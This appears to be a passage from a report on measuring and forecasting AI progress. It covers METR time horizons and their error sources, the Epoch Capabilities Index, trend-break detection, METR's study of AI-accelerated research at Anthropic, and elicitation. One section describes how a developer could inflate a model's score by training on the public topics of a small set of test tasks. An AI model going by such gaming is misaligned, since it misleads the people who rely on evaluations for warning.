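METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, described even the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, objected to claims that the newest model had broken the graph. He wrote in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the same tasks still left plenty of room for improvement if one required 80 or 95 percent success. This is true, but horizons at those success rates depend heavily on the shape of the curve and on a few failures at short tasks.

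METR's November update added much longer tasks, but extending the scale gets more expensive with every doubling. METR pays its testers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to quit their jobs to take part. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* puts the cost of timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks at over a million dollars. That is a high estimate, at more than $300 an hour, but the timing would still cost $160,000 at METR's minimum rate, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

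Cost had already kept the original study small. In a comment on abstractapplic's *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025), Kwa said that METR had made as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable. At the current pace, the horizon grows by about a fifth in the month a person spends on a month-long task.

### How long the tasks really take people

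Errors in the human times carry over to the horizons. In METR's analysis, 80 percent of individual attempts fell within about three times the true length of the task, and 80 percent of researchers' estimates fell within four times. METR also suspects that most of its longest tasks are shorter than recorded, since the extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Its attempt to correct for this lowered the leading models' horizons by about 30 percent, but METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

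That November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend, carrying the uncertainty in human times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent, because a failure after six hours suggests that the task takes longer than six hours. METR leaves these attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

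ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be shorter than a typical tester would need. This would understate newer models' horizons more than older models', and the true trend would be steeper than the graph shows.

Missing data on long tasks is a similar problem. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January set, and estimated the rest. Tom Cunningham, also at METR, warned that a consistent error in these estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. The long-run trend is less vulnerable to such an error because it covers tasks whose lengths differ by a factor of about 10,000, but a forecast for the next year relies mostly on the long tasks.

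Witkin's more basic complaint is that METR's human testers were far too small and biased a sample to represent software engineers. METR recruited its HCAST testers mainly through its employees' professional networks, and the original study used 286 successful attempts at 97 tasks, about three per task. He also objects that METR paid by the hour, which rewards slow work, though METR also paid bonuses for success and speed.

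METR agrees that its task times are probably too long for an expert in familiar surroundings, and Kwa accepts that top engineers would be faster than METR's testers. If all the times are too long by the same factor, the date moves as in the table above. Witkin's objection applies most strongly to treating a particular horizon as a fact about engineers in general, and less strongly to the doubling time.

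### Test tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks are less messy than most jobs. They come with clear instructions, a program scores them, and few involve other people, limited resources or mistakes that can't be undone. METR gave each longer task a "messiness" score from 0 to 16. Second Thoughts notes that the average was 3.2 and that no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

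In the original study, no model succeeded on more than 30 percent of the messier half of the tasks. Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result, because the messier tasks are closer to real work. The figure covers models from early 2025 and earlier, so it doesn't show what current models can do. METR found that models succeeded less often on messy tasks but improved at a similar rate, which again would delay the date without changing the slope of the trend. But even METR's messiest tasks were fairly tidy, so the finding may not extend to a job that scores 14 for messiness.

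Witkin also estimates that about a third of the HCAST tasks in the original study had public solutions, which models could have memorised. METR puts the share at about 15 percent of all tasks in the revised set. When METR dropped these tasks, most 50 percent horizons changed by 5 to 10 percent. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of that drop came from five AI research problems, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

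It is harder to rule out that companies prepared their models for the test, deliberately or by accident. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the test had only 14 tasks in the range from one to four hours, where the leading models of 2025 fell, and that the topics of those tasks were public. A company that trained its model on those topics could raise the model's horizon a great deal without making it much more capable in general.

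METR's defence is partly that other tests show similar growth. Its follow-up study found exponential trends in several other fields, and *WeirdML Time Horizons* found a doubling time of about five months on an unrelated machine-learning benchmark. Witkin replied on Transformer that these tests share METR's faults, because many of their human times are annotators' guesses, their tasks are just as unrealistic, and AI companies train hard for all of them. WeirdML's human times are indeed estimates, made by a language model. Agreement between such tests makes it less likely that METR's result is a fluke of its particular tasks, but it can't reveal an error they all share.

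Data from AI companies' own work is a better check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often coding agents completed the company's internal research tasks without help.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 percent at launching them, and 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

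The October figures imply a 50 percent horizon of a little over two hours, about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. The gap is wider at 80 percent. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam calculates that agents reached 80 percent success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Google published a chart for a single period, with its Gemini Argon model. Forecasters infer horizons from a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number. Those horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's.

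Some of that gap arises because the hours are counted differently. METR counts the hours a newcomer to the project would need, while a company's estimate may assume someone who already knows it. Naam says this could account for a factor of up to 10. The standard of success also differs, because automated tests can pass code that a colleague would reject. METR's *Notas de investigación*, a list of its research notes, summarises a finding that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the test-passing code changes by recent agents.

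Naam also argues that the gap is growing, which would matter more for a forecast because it affects the rate. OpenAI's figures support him at 80 percent success but less clearly at 50. Fitting METR's curve to the table above, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths in the two ranges, gives these rough horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
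| 80 percent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, slower than METR's 3.6 months but faster than the older figure of seven. The 80 percent horizon barely changed, but the 80 percent figures are a long extrapolation, because each month has only two data points and neither is near 80 percent. Researchers may also have given agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some progress.

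At five months per doubling, OpenAI's agents would reach a 50 percent horizon of 167 hours about 31 months after October 2026, in the spring of 2029. METR's trend gives 2027. The 2029 date is a better guide to when agents could take over month-long projects inside a company, and the 2027 date to when they could do tidy, checkable tasks of that length. Outsiders can't make the same comparison for Anthropic, because it redacted most of the evidence that METR, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), found most informative.

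### Tasks that depend on judgement

METR's November update also included tasks that no program can grade well. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

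A likely reason is that reinforcement learning is hard to apply when success takes a long time to confirm, and it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on the open-ended ones.

Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks, but this finding does not provide the doubling time needed to calculate a date. The all-or-nothing judgement that a design is "not useful" would also hide partial progress. Researchers could instead record how much work each design would need to become usable. A fall from three days to three hours would be an early sign of progress.

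These results are as important as the 27-hour horizon for warning about AI that does AI research. A system that can carry out a month of well-specified programming may speed up research greatly, but people would still have to decide what is worth building and whether the result is good.

### Which horizon would be human level

The most common target is tasks that take a person a month, partly because few jobs require anyone to plan or work alone for longer. Second Thoughts accepts that an AI able to do anything a person could do remotely in a month would be ready to automate much of the economy. But the trend is for software tasks, and it reads the original study mainly as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts of AGI.

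A fixed success rate of 50 percent is also a poor marker, because the rate needed for an ability to be useful varies from job to job. Kwa puts it above 98 percent for some tasks. People also fail more often on long tasks, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest task at which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers.

That crossing point doubled every 1.9 months, while the ordinary horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. To see why, suppose people succeed half the time on 20-hour tasks, with a slope β of 0.3, and models have a slope of 0.6. A model with a 50 percent horizon of 5 hours is then more reliable than people on tasks shorter than 1.25 hours. If its horizon doubles to 10 hours, the crossing point rises fourfold, to 5 hours. The closer the two slopes are, the faster the crossing point moves, and if they become equal,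 the curves never cross.

The post roughly estimated that models would reach human-level horizons in 2026 or 2027. METR's finding in November that models usually match or beat skilled people on its coding and optimisation tasks fits this estimate, at least for tidy software work. Comparing models with people is a better standard than an arbitrary 50 percent success rate, but it needs good data on how often people fail, and METR's data on this are poor because testers often gave up for irrelevant reasons. In the discussion under *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the proposal's author says its main point was to caution against treating horizons at a fixed success rate as a direct measure of progress towards human level, rather than to give an accurate date.

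A system's time horizon on software tasks, however long, would not show that it can do the full range of an ordinary adult's mental work. In a follow-up study, METR found horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models misread what was on the screen. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, computer use would reach any given horizon 19 to 24 months after software did. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. These figures are for 2025 models, and the gaps may have narrowed since. But because horizons can differ this much, a forecast of human-level AI would need a separate horizon for each kind of work, and the forecast date would depend on the shortest one.

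Time may not be the right measure of difficulty for every kind of work. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance software jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not correlate with a model's chance of success. Price should roughly follow the hours a job takes, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why there was no correlation.

Kwa sees a good argument that AGI would have an infinite horizon, since it could do tasks of any length that people can. The horizon would then have to start growing faster than exponentially at some point, and the date AGI arrives would depend on when that began and how sharply growth sped up. In one forecasting model, from the AI Futures Project, changing the single number that controls this speedup moves the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

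What a very long horizon would mean is also unclear. A person on a three-year project talks to colleagues and gets regular feedback from a manager. A model with a three-year horizon might be able to replace that person under the same supervision, or to do the whole job alone. Kwa says there is no right answer, because none of METR's tasks involved interacting with a person.

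## Combining many tests into one index, and detecting a change of pace

Long trends are hard to measure because timing people on increasingly long tasks is expensive and most benchmarks saturate within a year or two. A capability index combines existing test results into one number for each model. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. Researchers use it, and AI companies use private versions of it, to judge whether progress has sped up. The pace matters for advance warning because any date predicted by extending a trend assumes a particular pace.

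### How the index links tests

No benchmark works for both old and new models. GPT-2, from 2019, would score zero on FrontierMath, while OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older language test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this with a method similar to item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. They give each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, and assume that

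expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's time-horizon curve, which uses the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. With a slope of 1, the formula gives these scores:

| Capability minus difficulty | Expected score |
|---|---|
| −2 | 12% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 98% |
| 6 | 99.8% |

A gain of two units adds 38 percentage points in the middle of the range but less than 2 at the top. On a test of 100 questions, the difference between the last two rows is one or two answers, which a couple of faulty questions could hide. A saturated test therefore shows that a model is well above the test's difficulty but not how far above. Similarly, a test that is much too hard shows that a model is well below its difficulty but not how far below.

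Models that take more than one test make it possible to compare the tests on a single scale. Suppose an old model scores 88 percent on an easy test and 50 percent on a medium one, and all slopes are 1. The medium test must be two units harder than the easy one. If a newer model scores 88 percent on the medium test and 50 percent on a hard one, the hard test is two units harder than the medium one, and the newer model is two units more capable than the old one. The newer model should therefore score 98 percent on the easy test, and the old model should score 12 percent on the hard test, although neither has taken that test.

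In practice the links are many and noisy, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. They gave the computer no release dates or figures for training computation, so the steady rise in capability they found over time is a result, not an assumption.

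Slopes differ widely between benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI with WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark that has the same difficulty on the index. A model needs to gain about 13 index points to go from 20 to 80 percent on ARC-AGI, but about 35 on WeirdML, so ARC-AGI is better at separating models of similar ability and WeirdML is useful over a wider range. Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 percent, since a model with only very high or very low scores is hard to place.

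### What a point on the index means

The scores alone do not determine the index's scale. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the gaps between them, and therefore every predicted score, unchanged. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes would also leave the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

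On that scale, a model at 170 is as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ratios between scores don't measure relative capability, because they depend on which two fixed points Epoch AI chose, just as ratios between Celsius temperatures depend on where zero is set. The model at 170 scores 1.3 times as high as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but if Epoch AI had chosen 10 and 30 as the fixed points, it would have scored 50, five times as high as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

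Ratios between gains are meaningful. A model family that gained 15 points one year and 30 the next has doubled its pace, and this would be true under any choice of fixed points. However, it depends on the formula being right. Equal gains on the index are equal steps along the assumed curve, but a step near the top could take more research than a lower one, or make more difference in the world.

The index has no maximum and no mark for human-level AI, so it is better for measuring the pace of progress than the distance left to that level. Giving people the same tests would put them on the scale, but a single position might not describe them well. A test like ARC-AGI-3, which was easy for people when AI still failed it, would put people far above AI, while a test of graduate-level science might put the same people below AI.

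A single number also hides differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its field. The index also depends on the mix of tests. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make its subject count double, and the collection that Ho and colleagues used probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning.

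### Finding a break in a trend

To detect a speed-up, Ho and colleagues fit a line with one bend to the scores of the best models, and use a computer to choose the date of the bend. They count the change as a doubling of pace if the slope after the bend is at least twice the slope before it.

In tests on synthetic data with a known pace and a moderate amount of noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when all models sped up together. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the moderate level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Whether the speed-up was twofold or eightfold made little difference.

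The method also gave many false alarms. It reported a speed-up in an average of 38 percent of the simulated records that contained none, and this rate ranged from 14 to 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the record. If one period in five contained a real doubling and the method caught every one, 100 periods would produce 20 true alarms and about 30 false ones, so only 40 percent of alarms would be right. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible speed-ups that people then investigate in other ways.

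On real data, the best-fitting bend was in April 2024, when the pace rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year on the original scale. That is a factor of 1.95, just below the threshold of 2, so a pass-or-fail rule would not have detected this near-doubling.

Whether the data show a bend also depends on the kind of line the researcher fits. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight shapes, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. Epoch AI fitted each shape to the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the test. This guards against favoring a shape that fits the past well only because it is flexible.

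Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons, a mathematics index and an index built from WeirdML. On the first three, two separate lines, one for "reasoning" models and one for the rest, predicted better than a single straight line. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, arrived in 2024. They brought a one-off jump in scores and a trend about two to three times as steep as that of other models. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate.

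WeirdML showed no speed-up. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers had not trained models for those conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The three measures that did show a speed-up all concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. That speed-up could be real but not extend to most of the mental work an ordinary adult does.

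Frequent releases can also create an apparent speed-up, because a company that publishes a model every month adds more high points to the chart than one that publishes twice a year. Epoch AI removed this effect by repeating the analysis with scores filled in for the days between releases, and its main conclusions did not change.

### A one-off step or a faster pace

Suppose a company's models gain 15 points a year, and then an unusually large training run adds a one-off 10 points. The models gain 25 points that year. A straight line through the year looks like a 1.7-fold speed-up, though the underlying pace is still 15. The two explanations give the same total at first and very different totals later:

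| Total gain after | No change | One-off step of 10 | Pace of 25 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 15 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 years | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| 3 years | 45 | 55 | 75 |

The gap between the last two columns grows by less than one point a month. If individual models scatter by about 3 points around their trend, it would take roughly four months of new releases to tell which explanation is right.

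Catching up with a rival produces the same numbers. If a company starts the year 10 points behind its rival and draws level while the rival gains 15, it has gained 25. It can't repeat this the next year, because the gap has closed.

Both explanations came up earlier in 2026 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a larger model than its predecessors. Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the ECI, which adds non-public benchmarks. In the newsletter post *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi wrote that the trend was remarkably clear until Mythos came out above it. Anthropic interviewed the researchers involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not to help from AI. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd cautioned that an apparent speed-up on agentic tasks was a single data point, which might come from an increase in training computation too large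 to sustain.

Ramez Naam argued that Claude had only moved from well below OpenAI's models to slightly above them, so the field had not sped up. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed whether that comparison meant much. The newsletter's view was that Claude should be compared with earlier Claude models, because the weaknesses that lowered their scores should have lowered Mythos's score too. That is a fair reply if the weaknesses persisted. But if Anthropic had fixed some of them, Claude's scores would rise faster than its rivals' for a while without any lasting change of pace.

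### METR's study of Anthropic

METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and published its assessment on 5 November. Anthropic gave it test scores for unreleased models, records of training computation and efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, internal surveys and forecasts. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a small amount of the information METR requested because it considered it too sensitive.

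On Anthropic's version of the index, scores since October 2025 had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate, which also draws on the other evidence, is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the project's staff held this view, though they still disagreed among themselves.

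Including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who saw only the public models could argue for a single jump at Mythos, but the internal models continued the steeper trend.

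However, they may not be three independent confirmations. In a forum comment in *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) points out that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models and score only 1.6 or 1.7 points away from them. The commenter thinks each shares an underlying model with its public counterpart. At the new pace of about 29 points a year, a gap that size is about three weeks of progress.

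### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR's best guess is that about 80 percent of the speed-up in October 2026 comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considers this number very uncertain. If the pace has doubled, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and without it Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role when the speed-up began in late 2025, which fits Anthropic's account of Mythos as the product of human research.

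METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up, and it also considered other explanations. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an edited podcast episode, that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted.

Growth in spending is harder to rule out from the public evidence, because a company can spend more on staff, experiments and running its own models as research assistants, as well as on training runs. If most of the gain comes from running far more agents, AI is still doing the work, but the pace could fall back once the budget for agents stops growing so fast. METR saw figures for staff numbers and agent spending, but readers of the public report can't assess those figures themselves.

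Most of the evidence Anthropic allowed METR to publish about AI's role is indirect. The speed-up began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. One researcher said people found promising directions because they could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked. Rodriguez reports that by August Claude was doing about a quarter of its research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year. Staff told METR that most of the benefit still came from AI assisting people.

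Employees who used the most capable internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because one person's speed is not the company's speed. The polls are at least compatible with a doubling of the company's speed. If AI makes 55 percent of the necessary work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, all the work takes about half as long, since 0.45 + 0.55 / 12 is about 0.5. Because the other 45 percent would still take the same time, even infinitely fast AI on the first part would raise the overall speed-up only to about 2.2 times.

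METR looked for limits of this kind in algorithms, computing and data, and found none that seemed likely to stop progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it says it is not confident in the conclusion.

### How well the doubling stands up

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known alternative reading. Mythos came from a much bigger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off gain. After allowing for that gain, he found that the remaining trend was only about 1.4 times as fast as before. With an old pace of 15 points a year, the faster trend would add 21 points, and a one-off gain of about 8 points would account for the rest of a 29-point year.

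In dprkay's redrawing of METR's chart, a step at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data well, but a step with no change of slope does not. The size of the speed-up therefore depends on how much of the rise one assigns to the step. Ord's figure of 1.4 is below METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the index, but this does not rule it out, because such an interval mainly measures how far scores scatter around a chosen pair of lines, and Ord drew different lines. His figure is within METR's wider overall range of 1.3 to 3.

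Rodriguez reports that METR repeated its analysis with different statistical methods and benchmarks, and with some models left out, and that almost every version showed a speed-up by a factor of about two. One odd benchmark or model is therefore unlikely to have produced the result.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the index was not METR's main reason for its conclusion, but the only part of the analysis that Anthropic had not redacted. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. METR may well be right, but outsiders can't use evidence they haven't seen to choose between 1.4 and 2.

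Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and its redactions removed most of METR's best evidence. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal. Even with full access, METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to combine the evidence, since much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and help others go faster. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, so evidence of fast progress could also have made it more attractive to investors. METR takes no payment from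 AI companies for its evaluations, though KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that it accepts free access to their models.

Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR says this could mean that Anthropic was catching up, or that its models were less tuned to the tests than its rivals' were. METR also gives reasons why Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later speed-up look larger. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but came away convinced.

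The index favours tasks that a program can check, so it may exaggerate AI's improvement in other work. Naam argues this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's internal records. But the index can also understate progress. Rodriguez notes METR's observation that improvement in AI's mathematics scores has not sped up much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

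The public evidence that Anthropic's progress on checkable tasks has sped up is stronger than the evidence for any particular size of speed-up. Scores from later models should help narrow down the size. If the old pace was 15 points a year, Ord's reading predicts a gain of 21 points over the next year and METR's predicts about 29. With 3 points of scatter, the two should become distinguishable after four or five months, in the spring of 2027, if Anthropic publishes the scores and does not make another unusually large training run before then.

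### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google DeepMind reported a different result in October 2026. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* describes an internal capability index that had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and to organisational investment.

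The two findings are compatible if AI has sped up research at one company and not yet at the other. They could also reflect different interpretations of similar charts. DeepMind had one recent model above its line and attributed it to extra resources, much as Ord explains Mythos. METR had several models above the old line and concluded that the slope had changed. Neither company has published enough of its index for outsiders to apply the same method to both.

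DeepMind's position may also have changed since. In late November, The News International reported an interview in which DeepMind's technology chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, where AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. An index can't confirm that so soon, because a change in slope only becomes visible after months of releases.

It would be unsafe to apply Anthropic's factor to every company in the field. A forecast of when the first company will reach some ability depends on whichever company is leading at each moment, and the leader's pace can rise even when the average company's does not.

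### What a faster pace does to lead time

If the pace rises by some factor, the time left on the old trend shrinks by the same factor. The delay in noticing the change then uses up part of what remains:

months left = (lead time on the old trend / speed-up) − months taken to notice

Suppose an event lies 30 index points above the best model when the pace changes. At 15 points a year, that is 24 months away. The table shows how much time remains if people notice after three months, as in the simulations by Ho and colleagues, or after 13 months:

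| Speed-up | Months left if noticed after 3 months | Months left if noticed after 13 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 11 |
| 1.4 times | 14 | 4 |
| 2 times | 9 | None: the event came a month earlier |
| 3 times | 5 | None: the event came five months earlier |

If people need 11 months to respond, as in the earlier example, a doubling of the pace leaves them too little time even if they notice it after three months. A 1.4-fold speed-up leaves them enough time, but only if they notice it early. The dispute between Ord and METR therefore matters in practice.

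METR's publication came thirteen months after the steeper trend began in October 2025, but the public had some information before then. Anthropic's August risk report said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2, though METR found that the report understated the acceleration overall. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the document Anthropic published with the model, later gave a figure of 1.7. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

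A one-off jump in scores brings the event forward by less than a lasting increase in pace does. If the models jump 10 points and then continue at 15 points a year, the event in the example is 16 months away instead of 24, and later forecasts can use the old pace.

A compounding speed-up would be much worse. Rodriguez describes a sequence in which each two years' worth of progress takes less time than the last: one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. That would be eight years of progress at the old pace in under two years, with half of it in the last four and a half months. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.

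The doubling does not show that progress will compound. For that to happen, each improvement in AI would have to speed up research enough to overcome whatever makes the next improvement harder. METR saw some signs that growth rates had recently risen further, and could not rule out much faster progress within six months. But over one year, a steady doubling looks like the start of a compounding series, just as a one-time jump looks like a lasting increase in pace.

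Index scores also give only late evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. A model's score reflects the research that went into it, most of which happened before the model existed. Any help the model gives researchers can appear only in its successors' scores. Records of how researchers use the model could show the effect sooner, but much of that evidence from Anthropic is redacted in METR's report.

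## Why a score can be too low or too high

Predicting a date or detecting a change of pace assumes that each score is close to what the model can do. Scores that are too low delay the warning, and scores that are too high may lead people to raise a false alarm. On the imaginary test where the best system gains 4 points a month, a score 12 points too low delays the alert by three months. A constant error only moves the date, as with time horizons, but an error that grows with each new model also distorts the apparent pace. Mistaken human task times and tests too small to register a rare success add further errors.

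### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, computing time and extra training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models, and its paper *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* presents thorough elicitation as a way to avoid underestimating them.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how large the underestimate could be. They expressed the gain from each technique as extra training computation. Suppose a model trained with computation C performs as well with the technique as a model trained with a larger amount, C′, performs without it. Then

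compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train, so the fine-tuning helped as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training compute would have. It took about 0.1 percent as much computing as the original training run. Prompting a model to think step by step helped as much as a more than 9-fold increase on many benchmarks and required no training, although each answer took about ten times as much computing.

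Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. If the computing used in the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, a gain of 5 would equal about 14 months of growth, and a gain of 20 about 26 months. But the gains often applied only to certain kinds of task, and Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate because they relied on other researchers' published results. Current models also reason step by step by default, so testers can no longer miss that gain by accident.

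The more recent evidence is mostly about computing time. Testers usually stop a model after a fixed number of tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues raised that limit, let models summarise their earlier work when they ran short of space, and allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt. They tested six models on five benchmarks, with five attempts per task under each set of conditions, and added results from two cybersecurity tests.

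| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

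Gains on the software tests may be small partly because the limit rose so little. HealthBench scores, by contrast, barely moved even with about 600 times the usual limit. The FrontierMath result is shaky because it comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

This kind of testing can also produce scores that are too high. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was right, even when the model had no way to identify which one. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when it wasn't. People breaking into a computer get that feedback, but it usually isn't available for open questions. It would not be fair to compare either result with a baseline from people who had one try.

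In cybersecurity, the token limit affects the trend as well as the score. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) gives the leading models' 80 percent time horizon on hacking tasks under two limits. The horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the previous year was also about 60 percent steeper under the higher limit. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest ones first. Newer models also make better use of the extra tokens. In one simulated attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

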